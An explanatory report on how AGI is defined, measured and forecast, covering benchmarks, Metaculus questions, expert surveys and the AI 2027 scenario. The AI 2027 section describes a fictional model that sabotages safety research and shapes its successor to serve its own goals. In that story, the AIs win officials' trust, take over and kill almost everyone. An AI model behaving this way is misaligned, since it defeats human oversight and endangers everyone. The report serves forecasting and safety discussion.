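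OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave only the higher figure in its opening summary. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) points out that many reports compared that figure with the 7.8 per cent scored by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the standard harness. The fair comparison is between 62.7 and 7.8 per cent, which is still a very large improvement. The title of Constantin's article goes too far, because the adapter preserved work that Astra had done and did not solve any games for it.

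With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra also took fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient for longer. It still does not call Astra AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve them with the standard harness.

### Testing AI on paid work

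OpenAI's Charter defines AGI in terms of "economically valuable work", which games and mathematics problems measure only indirectly. The Remote Labor Index, created by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, uses real freelance projects. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total. Human judges compare the AI's finished work with the professional's. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

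The best rate was 2.5 per cent when the index appeared in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 per cent in July 2026, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, the model that had prompted the talk of an AGI era two months earlier. On this evidence, Astra falls well short of the Charter's definition, which requires a system to outperform people at most such work.

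Some of the increase came from a better test setup. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each model a computer with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a second AI agent to criticise the work until it improved. The Center argues that this setup resembles how people use the models, but it also means that the rise from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent reflects the combined progress of the models and the software around them.

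The models' abilities were also uneven in the July results. They finished some coding and digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours, but they could not do some tasks that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music or trying out a fast-moving game. Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring much better than its predecessors, but the prongs holding the stone were still unprofessional. When asked for a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive one, but its actual three-dimensional model was misshapen and had no surface detail. Such tricks easily fool an AI judge. One that the center tried put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9 per cent, while human judges put it at 6.3 per cent.

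Freelance projects are also more clearly defined than most jobs. A freelancer receives a written brief and the necessary files, while an employee often has to find out what the problem is and who has the information. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that tests like this one use tasks too self-contained to indicate that AI could take over a whole profession.

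Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work to come closer to these conditions. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) used regular tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 per cent of the available marks. After newer versions appeared, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. These findings are compatible because a report that meets two-thirds of its requirements may still be unusable.

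By late 2026, the best systems could solve research-level mathematics problems, learn an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people, and complete about two in five freelance projects to a professional standard. They could not yet be trusted with a whole office job, and none of these tests involved physical work.

### Whether AGI is too vague to measure

Some people conclude from this that AGI is too vague to measure, and a few deny that it would be a milestone. The reactions to Astra support the charge of vagueness, because people disagree about what AGI means, and more data about Astra would not settle that. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent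 system would learn better than people do from less reading. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* applied criteria the consultancy had written down in August 2025 and declared that AGI was here.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) sets out criteria for judging definitions of AGI and applies them to the psychometric definition. That definition does well because psychologists fixed the structure of abilities beforehand, so a company cannot meet it by choosing the areas in which its model excels. But it covers many abilities without requiring a system to transfer them to new conditions, and it leaves unclear whether answering prompts is enough to qualify.

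The other tests have different faults. ARC-AGI-3 tests adaptation to new situations, but only in games. The Remote Labor Index uses realistic work, but its projects do not require a system to learn a job over several months. Scores have risen on all these tests, and because their faults differ, the faults are unlikely to explain the improvement. The best result on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects rose about sixteenfold in thirteen months. OpenAI's models went from less than 1 per cent to 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 within 2026. The top score on Epoch AI's index of general capability rose from 150 in August 2025 to 162 in June 2026.

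The tests are not fully independent, since companies sometimes train models on material that closely resembles the questions, and better harnesses can raise several scores at once. The freelance index is harder to inflate because people inspect the finished work. Together, the results are good evidence that AI systems became both more capable and more general between 2025 and 2026.

These scores are much weaker evidence of how far AI still is from general intelligence. In September Astra scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench and, with the provider adapter, 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, and nobody knows which benchmark better tracks general intelligence. Epoch AI's index doesn't specify a score that would count as AGI. An average can also rise while one ability fails to improve, as happened with long-term memory between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A government that wants to tighten its rules as AI improves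 can use measures like these, but they would have been little help to a court asked to rule on the Microsoft contract.

A government also couldn't use an exact AGI score to predict when particular dangers will arrive. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could come before or after AGI, including systems that can create a pandemic virus, attack a power grid or carry out AI research without people. A system might be able to design such a virus even if it scored zero for long-term memory.

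## Forecasting questions and surveys that put a date on AGI

A benchmark can measure progress without anyone deciding what counts as AGI, but a forecast of AGI's arrival can't be checked unless that is decided in advance. The forecasting website Metaculus has used lists of tests to define AGI, while survey organisers have usually described it in a sentence or two and asked researchers for a date. The resulting dates run from 2027 to 2116, and much of that spread comes from differences in wording.

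### Metaculus's two questions

On Metaculus, volunteers forecast events and the site combines their answers into a community prediction. Two of its questions are about when the first "weakly general" AI and the first "general" AI will appear. Each question has four tests, and a single system has to pass them all.

| Kind of test | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes text, images and audio files |
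| Language and knowledge | Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | Average at least 90% on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject |
| Problem-solving | Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a collection called APPS, at the first attempt |
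| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from written instructions |

The Loebner Prize was an annual chatbot contest whose silver prize was for a program that judges could not tell from a person in typed conversation. Winograd schemas are sentences that require everyday knowledge to understand. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the reader has to work out that "it" means the trophy. In an adversarial Turing test, the judges ask questions meant to expose the machine.

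*How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* notes that the tests for weakly general AI are meant to be "easily completable by a typical college-educated human". According to the copy of the question kept by Our World in Data (2023), the system must be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, for example, or to name the objects it sees during a game. A company therefore couldn't pass by combining a separate chess engine, chatbot and game-player. A direct demonstration would settle either the weakly general AI question or the general AI question. The general AI question could also be settled by a credible statement from the system's developers, or by a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts.

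Both questions were still unresolved on 26 October 2026, when the community's median date was 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for general AI. The middle half of the combined forecast ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029 for weakly general AI, and from March 2028 to October 2036 for general AI.

The early end of the range for weakly general AI had already passed when Metaculus displayed it. Some forecasters may have believed that an existing system would qualify once tested, since the rules date a qualifying system from the day its developers first described its abilities. Others may not have updated an old forecast.

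Sarma and colleagues report that the community's median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, and the October figure for general AI is more than two years earlier still. The median for the weaker question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), has recently moved later. It was 7 February 2027 at the end of June 2025, and by October 2026 it was seven months later. AI improved very quickly between those dates, so the delay probably has more to do with the tests than with the technology.

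A third Metaculus question is how many months will separate weakly general AI from the first superintelligence. The median forecast was 28.1 months, and the middle half ranged from 8 months to nearly 10 years. Adding 28 months to September 2027 gives January 2030 for superintelligence, ten months before the median date for general AI, which must be able to build a model car. Medians cannot strictly be added this way, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, against about 1,900 for general AI. Even so, the mismatch is a reason not to treat the three forecasts as one consistent timetable.

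### How a list of tests shifts the date

Requiring four results at once pushes the date back, even if each result is likely on its own. The invented figures below illustrate this, assuming that the tests are independent and equally likely to be passed by a given year.

| By the end of | Chance of passing any one test | Chance of passing all four |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 50% | 6% |
| 2028 | 70% | 24% |
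| 2029 | 84% | 50% |
| 2030 | 90% | 66% |

A forecaster with these beliefs would give 2027 as the median date for each test but 2029 for the whole set. The delay would disappear if any system that passed one test also passed the others. Real tests are only partly linked, because better reasoning helps with both exams and programming but helps less with making a robot grip a small plastic part.

An obsolete test can also keep a question open after systems have the ability the question is about. The Loebner contest was last held in 2019, and nobody ever won its silver prize. Suppose a system could pass all four tests today, but each year there is only a 20 per cent chance that someone stages a suitable Turing test. The chance that the question would still be open after three years is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent, so the median date would fall more than three years after the ability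 existed.

The weaker question has several features of this kind. In 2023 its wording required a system to have seen fewer than ten SAT papers in training, and companies that train models on a large part of the internet have no commercial reason to meet that condition. Companies also train their chatbots to admit to being AI, while a Turing test rewards a system for passing as human. The ability to learn a 1980s video game in under 100 hours would attract few subscribers.

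The Turing test may still be the hardest of the four, for better reasons. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that it is the only one with opponents who adapt to the system they face. Unlike an exam with set questions, a suspicious judge who notices a weakness changes the questions to test it. But a machine might fail because it knew too much or typed too fast, which would be weak evidence about its intelligence.

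Lists of tests can also make the date too early. A company could train one model specifically on exam problems, Winograd schemas and Montezuma's Revenge, and the model might pass while remaining poor at most office work. Sarma and colleagues expect this effect to dominate because a platform has to replace a broad idea of AGI with a few checkable results, which are usually easier to achieve.

### One survey, two dates 69 years apart

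Surveys describe AGI in general terms, which avoids relying on tests that become obsolete, but their results depend on how respondents interpret the description. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the largest such survey took place in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI journals and conferences took part, about 15 per cent of those invited.

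Some respondents answered a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others answered a question about full automation of labour (FAOL), which exists when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both groups had instructions to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether automation would be feasible, regardless of whether anyone adopted it.

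| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (1,714 answers) | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| FAOL (774 answers) | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The surveyed researchers put FAOL 69 years after the other milestone, although the two should arrive at nearly the same time. A job consists of tasks, so if machines could do every task in nursing better and more cheaply than a nurse, they could do more or less the whole job. Grace and colleagues assigned questions to respondents at random, so one group is unlikely to have known more about AI than the other. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also produced gaps of more than sixty years.

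Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suggest several. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Their most common suggestions were in computing and mathematics, the fields they knew best and where AI has since advanced fastest. Thinking about difficult cases may have made them more cautious. Another possible cause is that respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption only when answering the HLMI question. Respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or imagined employers replacing their staff, despite the instruction. Sarma and colleagues make this last mistake when they describe FAOL as requiring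 economic deployment.

The answers also depended on how the question was asked. Half the respondents gave the probability of HLMI within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and their answers implied an even chance after 34 years, in about 2057. The other half gave the years when they thought its probability would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent, and their answers implied an even chance after 17 years, in about 2040. Grace and colleagues could not tell which form was more accurate, so they weighted the two equally, which put the combined estimate for an even chance at 2047.

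The statistical analysis adds more uncertainty. Each respondent supplied only three points, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve through them before averaging everyone's curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. These judgements matter most for distant dates. Half of the respondents gave probabilities only for periods of up to 50 years, ending in 2073, so for them a date such as 2116 comes from extending the curve.

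A government would be unwise to treat 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or 2116 for full automation of labor (FAOL) as a measurement and plan around it. Changes between surveys are more reliable, because the wording stayed almost the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for FAOL moved 48 years earlier. Even the form of the HLMI question that produced later dates gave 34 years in 2023, compared with 37 years for both forms combined in 2022, which suggests that researchers expected faster progress than before however the question was asked.

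### Newer panels

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025, puts questions repeatedly to AI scientists, economists, industry figures and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a round held between 20 April and 11 May 2026. This panel used a detailed definition of AGI, a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

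- **Performance:** it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- **Cost:** it costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If this happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median date of 2047.

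The 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that the panel eventually agrees, and there is a 20 per cent chance that it never does. Multiplying 80 per cent by 50 per cent gives roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050. The same calculation gives 20 per cent by 2039 and 60 per cent by 2065, so the chance would reach 50 per cent some time in the 2050s.

The date is surprisingly late, since this definition leaves out the physical work that HLMI includes. But the definition is stricter in that a model could outperform the best lawyers and programmers and still fail because it was only an average architect. The panel also has to agree that AGI exists, so the question is partly a forecast of future opinion.

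Readers can easily miss that detail, as an earlier round in 2025 showed. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarised the results on his blog as showing that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of a rapid-progress scenario by 2030. The question had instead asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled that scenario. Someone 90 per cent sure that progress would be moderate might still expect 23 per cent of the panel to call it rapid. After critics pointed out the difference, the institute corrected its own report.

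Other groups expect AGI much sooner. Wladawsky-Berger contrasts the panel with the heads of leading AI companies, who predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) reviews existing forecasts and possible limits on chips, data and algorithms, and concludes that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work, which is a much easier standard to meet than one that covers every occupation.

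Survey results depend on who answers, even when the wording stays the same. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 people, recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter about AI, who used the same definition of HLMI as Grace and colleagues. Half of them expected it by 2030, 17 years before the researchers' date. Most were early in their careers, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10 per cent chance that HLMI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. People who think AGI is near and dangerous are more likely to read such a newsletter, so the survey is a poor guide to what AI specialists in general believe.

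### How the forecasts have scored

AGI has not arrived on these definitions, so no forecast of its date has been proved right, and only forecasts of dates that have passed can be proved wrong. But forecasters have also made many predictions about smaller steps, and *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of these predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within 6 months typically took 6 to 18 months.

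| Prediction | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

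Todd was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel, so the typical forecast for the two tests was even further off. He blames part of his error on assuming that the faster progress since 2024 would slow down again. He also misjudged how test scores rise. The kind of improvement that takes a model from 2 to 4 per cent can later take it from 10 to 20 per cent, rather than 12.

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. Respondents to the 2023 survey had expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million reward. In a similar survey from December 2024, cited by Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given a 7 per cent chance of such a result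 by the end of 2027.

Some forecasts soon looked too low. In spring 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked experts to forecast 80 per cent time horizons, a measure from the testing organisation METR. A model's 80 per cent time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that its author's mid-January prediction about time horizons also looked clearly too low by early March.

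The errors ran in both directions. The 421 forecasters in the Epoch AI article predicted a score of 40 per cent on FrontierMath at the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7. They were slightly too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and much too pessimistic about revenue. They expected three leading companies to bring in a total of $16 billion, but the figure reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6 per cent did. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the speed in their own scenario, which describes an unusually fast route to superintelligence. They later raised the figure to about 75 per cent.

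Todd's review is a good reason to distrust anyone who dismisses early AGI dates as hype, but it does not show that AGI will come early. Someone can expect test scores to rise quickly and still think that the tests are weak evidence of general intelligence. Among the 421 forecasters, those who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the events of 2025 no better than those who expected it later. People underestimated what the models could do and how much customers would pay for them, but Todd notes that he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026.

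Forecasts of AGI itself have a poor track record. Sarma and colleagues write that people tend to predict AGI is 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked, although the evidence comes from a small set of old predictions. They also cite a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of debate. Being good at predicting next year's elections may not help much in predicting an event that has no precedent.

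### Disagreements about words and about facts

Sarma and colleagues compare five sources of evidence about AGI's arrival:

| Source | What it suggests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert surveys | Even chance of HLMI by 2047 | Answers change with the wording |
| Crowd forecasts | AGI in about 2033, as of early 2026 | Checkable tests are narrower than AGI |
| Models based on computing power | About 2050 in a 2020 model, about 2030 with newer data | Estimates of the brain's computing power differ enormously |
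| Extrapolated trends | AI completes week-long software projects by the late 2020s | A trend can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau |
| Investment | Large technology firms, which spend over $300 billion a year on AI, expect major advances | Firms may spend because they fear falling behind a rival |

Expert surveys, crowd forecasts and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. Sarma and colleagues count this agreement as stronger evidence than any single forecast, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because the people behind these estimates see the same product launches and read one another's work. If the trend in test scores misled one group, it would probably mislead the others.

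Much of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. The clearest case is the gap between the dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). The same population of researchers gave both dates at the same time, so new evidence about AI could not explain the gap. Forecasters also mix up capability, deployment and societal transformation, which can add decades to an apparent disagreement.

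Experts also disagree when they answer the same question. When the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked in 2025 whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, the most confident quarter of experts gave an 81 per cent chance and the least confident quarter gave 30 per cent. They disagreed about what AI would be able to do, not about what counts as AGI. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement in September 2026 supported the more confident group.

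Sarma and colleagues trace the factual disagreements about AGI to three issues: whether larger versions of current systems will be enough, how quickly AI will improve once it can do AI research, and how fast the economy will absorb it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks on which these systems depend, disagree on the first. In January 2026 Amodei predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. LeCun thinks language models don't understand the physical world and can't plan, and that human-level AI needs a different design. In 2024 he expected it to take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer.

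*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, October 2026) reports a survey that put the same questions to American adults and to staff at Anthropic, which published the study. Among the staff, 91 per cent expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public. More than half the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of American workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups had similar ideas about what capable AI would do to jobs, and differed mainly over how capable it would become.

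## The AI 2027 scenario and the automation of AI research

Surveys about AGI collect predictions of when machines will be able to do most or all human work. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025) treats AI research as more important than other kinds of work. In its scenario, a company's AI becomes able to do AI research, and each system helps to build a better one. Superintelligence arrives nine months after the first system that outperforms the best human programmers. The faster research also produces AI that can do most other jobs along the way.

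Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster, wrote the scenario with three others, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later because they put most of the probability on the years after 2027.

The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind AI 2027, has largely given up the term AGI in its forecasts. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses narrower milestones, starting with the Automated Coder. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is easier to judge than whether a system can do most economically valuable work, because it concerns one job at one employer. But the choice is hypothetical, and only the company's managers would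 know enough to say which they would choose.

### From a superhuman coder to superintelligence

The leading company in the scenario is the fictional OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain trains its models to be especially good at AI research and keeps the best ones for its own use. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure the benefit with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means the company improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in three weeks without AI. OpenBrain's first research model, Agent-1, gives a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026, and Agent-2 gives 3 in January 2027. Agent-3, the first superhuman coder, raises it to 4 in March and 10 by June. Agent-4 raises it to 50 in September.

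The multiplier applies only to algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from growth in computing power, which continues at its usual rate. So when OpenBrain's multiplier is 10, overall progress is only about five times as fast as it would otherwise be.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, defines four milestones and estimates how long people would need to get from each to the next without AI's help.

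| Milestone | Ability | Date in the scenario | Multiplier | Human research needed to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the best programmer's work on AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the best AI researcher's whole job on the same terms | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
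| Superintelligent AI researcher | Is vastly better at AI research than the best human | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | Is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 | 2,000 | – |

The figures in the last column assume a fixed supply of chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland then simulated how much AI would shorten each period. Four years of human research takes about four months when done at a speed that rises from 5 to 25 times normal.

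These estimates rely heavily on judgement, and their ranges are very wide. For the last step, Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80 per cent range runs from 2.4 to a million years of human research. Even if the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, they thought superintelligence could come at any time from June 2027 to after 2100, with a median of April 2028, four months later than in the story. A month-by-month narrative does not show this uncertainty because it gives each event a single date.

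General ability has a secondary role in the sequence. The summary of *AI 2027* places a "superhuman remote worker", with a multiplier of 100, after the superhuman AI researcher. OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI in July 2027, when it releases a cheap version of Agent-3 that is better than its typical employee. By then it has been using the full Agent-3 internally for about four months, so the public hears of AGI well after the acceleration has begun.

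### Who holds power in the two endings

In February 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2, the best American system, but the theft closes the gap only briefly. In August, China's leading company is two months behind. Its AI makes algorithmic research 10 times faster, while OpenBrain's makes it 25 times faster, so OpenBrain does as much of this research in two months as people would do in just over four years. China lags mainly because OpenBrain has 20 per cent of the world's computing power for AI, and all of China has 10 per cent. Copying spreads power less than it did in Hanson's examples of farming and industry, because a stolen model goes out of date within weeks.

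OpenBrain's safety team then finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. When researchers add random noise to copies of the model, the copies get better at some safety research, which suggests that the model had been sabotaging that work. An employee leaks the findings to the press in October. The government then sets up a joint oversight committee with the company. The scenario splits into two endings, one in which the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 and one in which it votes 6–4 to slow down.

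In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee keeps using Agent-4. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 wins officials' trust by giving them excellent advice. December 2027 is probably the last month when people could have regained control. American and Chinese AIs persuade their governments to build robot armies, then negotiate a peace under which both countries switch to a new joint system. That system inherits the two AIs' goals rather than the governments'. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons to make room for factories and solar panels. Presidents and chief executives keep their titles almost until the end but control nothing important.

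In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee brings in outside researchers, shuts down Agent-4 and replaces it with a model that reasons in readable English. The replacement speeds up AI research by a factor of only 20, compared with Agent-4's 70. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to close the AI projects of five American rivals and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent. By April 2028 the company has a superintelligence that appears to follow instructions.

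A committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President, now controls that system. The whole committee must approve any change to the AI's instructions, and members can read one another's conversations with it, so that nobody can use it to plot against the rest. The committee allows a mostly fair election in 2028. Kokotajlo and colleagues leave open whether it later gives up its power, since they think either outcome is plausible. They also consider how an insider might secretly make the AIs loyal to one person.

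In both endings of AI 2027, power ends up with very few. In the race ending, the AI's own goals and head start are enough to cause this. In the slowdown ending, it happens because the President closes down OpenBrain's American rivals, not because OpenBrain drives them out of business. A fast takeoff makes such a decision urgent but does not determine it, and another president might have shared the chips among several companies or put the oversight committee under Congress.

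OpenBrain's large lead is also an assumption. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that he did not expect any real company to get so far ahead. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) therefore gives OpenBrain two strong competitors, each only a month behind at the start of 2027.

Kokotajlo and colleagues recommended neither ending and published their own plan, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it calls for a deal among all major powers, with a slowdown that the United States and China could verify. Companies in several countries would approach superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a year. That would give governments time to deal with job losses and with the control that AI could give to a few companies and countries. The plan thus treats the speed of takeoff as partly a choice for governments.

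### When self-improvement accelerates

The scenario depends on a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software at an accelerating pace without needing more hardware. Suppose a company stops buying chips and gives all its software research to AI. Each time the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the last. Progress accelerates if the number of researchers grows faster than the amount of research each doubling requires.

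Forecasters express this as a number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Each new doubling of efficiency then requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Since twice as many AI researchers are available to do it, each doubling takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2

times as long as the one before. If r is 2, the required research grows 1.41 times while the workforce doubles, so the next doubling takes 0.71 times as long. If r is 0.8, the required research grows 2.38 times, and the next doubling takes 1.19 times as long. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. The table shows the first two cases, assuming that the first doubling takes six months.

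| Software efficiency | r = 2: months for this doubling | r = 2: total months | r = 0.8: months for this doubling | r = 0.8: total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 4 times | 4.2 | 10.2 | 7.1 | 13.1 |
| 8 times | 3.0 | 13.2 | 8.5 | 21.6 |
| 16 times | 2.1 | 15.4 | 10.1 | 31.7 |
| 32 times | 1.5 | 16.9 | 12.0 | 43.7 |
| 64 times | 1.1 | 17.9 | 14.3 | 58.0 |

Software becomes 64 times as efficient within 18 months in the first case and within five years in the second. Even the slower case would be remarkable for a company that had bought no new chips. The faster one cannot continue indefinitely, because the formula would produce infinitely many doublings in less than 21 months. Kokotajlo and colleagues guess that the cost of training a model like GPT-4 might halve another five to ten times before progress levels off, which would make training between 32 and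 about 1,000 times cheaper.

The two values of r roughly match the AI Futures Project's own models. In the model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the previous one. In the December 2025 model, with Lifland's median assumptions, each doubling would take 20 per cent longer than the previous one if AI improved only in its judgement about research.

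Nobody can yet measure r for fully automated research, so estimates rely on historical data. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) compared how quickly software had become more efficient with how quickly research on it had grown. They concluded that feedback from automated research could plausibly overcome the growing difficulty of finding improvements. However, AI companies' computing power grew along with their staff, so the record does not show what extra researchers would have achieved without extra chips.

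The AI Futures Project therefore focuses on research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from the results. Its estimate combines how much more a top researcher gets from an experiment than a typical one, how quickly AI's taste improves, and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In August 2026, Lifland estimated that a top researcher gets about four times as much from an experiment as a typical one. In 38 per cent of the December model's simulations, better taste alone made each doubling faster than the last. In 17 per cent, the acceleration was at least as strong as in *AI 2027*. That share rose to 35 per cent among simulations in which a superhuman coder arrived in 2027, because the model assumes that AI which learns coding quickly will probably learn taste quickly too.

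### Whether scarce computing power prevents an explosion

The most serious objection to this mechanism is that AI researchers need chips to run experiments. A million brilliant researchers sharing the same data centre may achieve little more than a thousand would.

Kokotajlo and colleagues included this limit in the scenario. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do as much coding as 50,000 of the best programmers working at 30 times human speed, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI. By June it uses 6 per cent of its computing power to run Agent-3 and 25 per cent for experiments.

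An example shows why the gain is so small. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, six for writing code and four for running experiments and discussing the results. If AI writes the code 100 times faster, the project still takes just over four weeks, so research goes about 2.5 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a hundredfold increase in coding speed would make research about five times as fast. Their estimate is higher partly because they expect a company with abundant programmers to reorganise its work, for instance by no longer switching its chips between projects while people write code.

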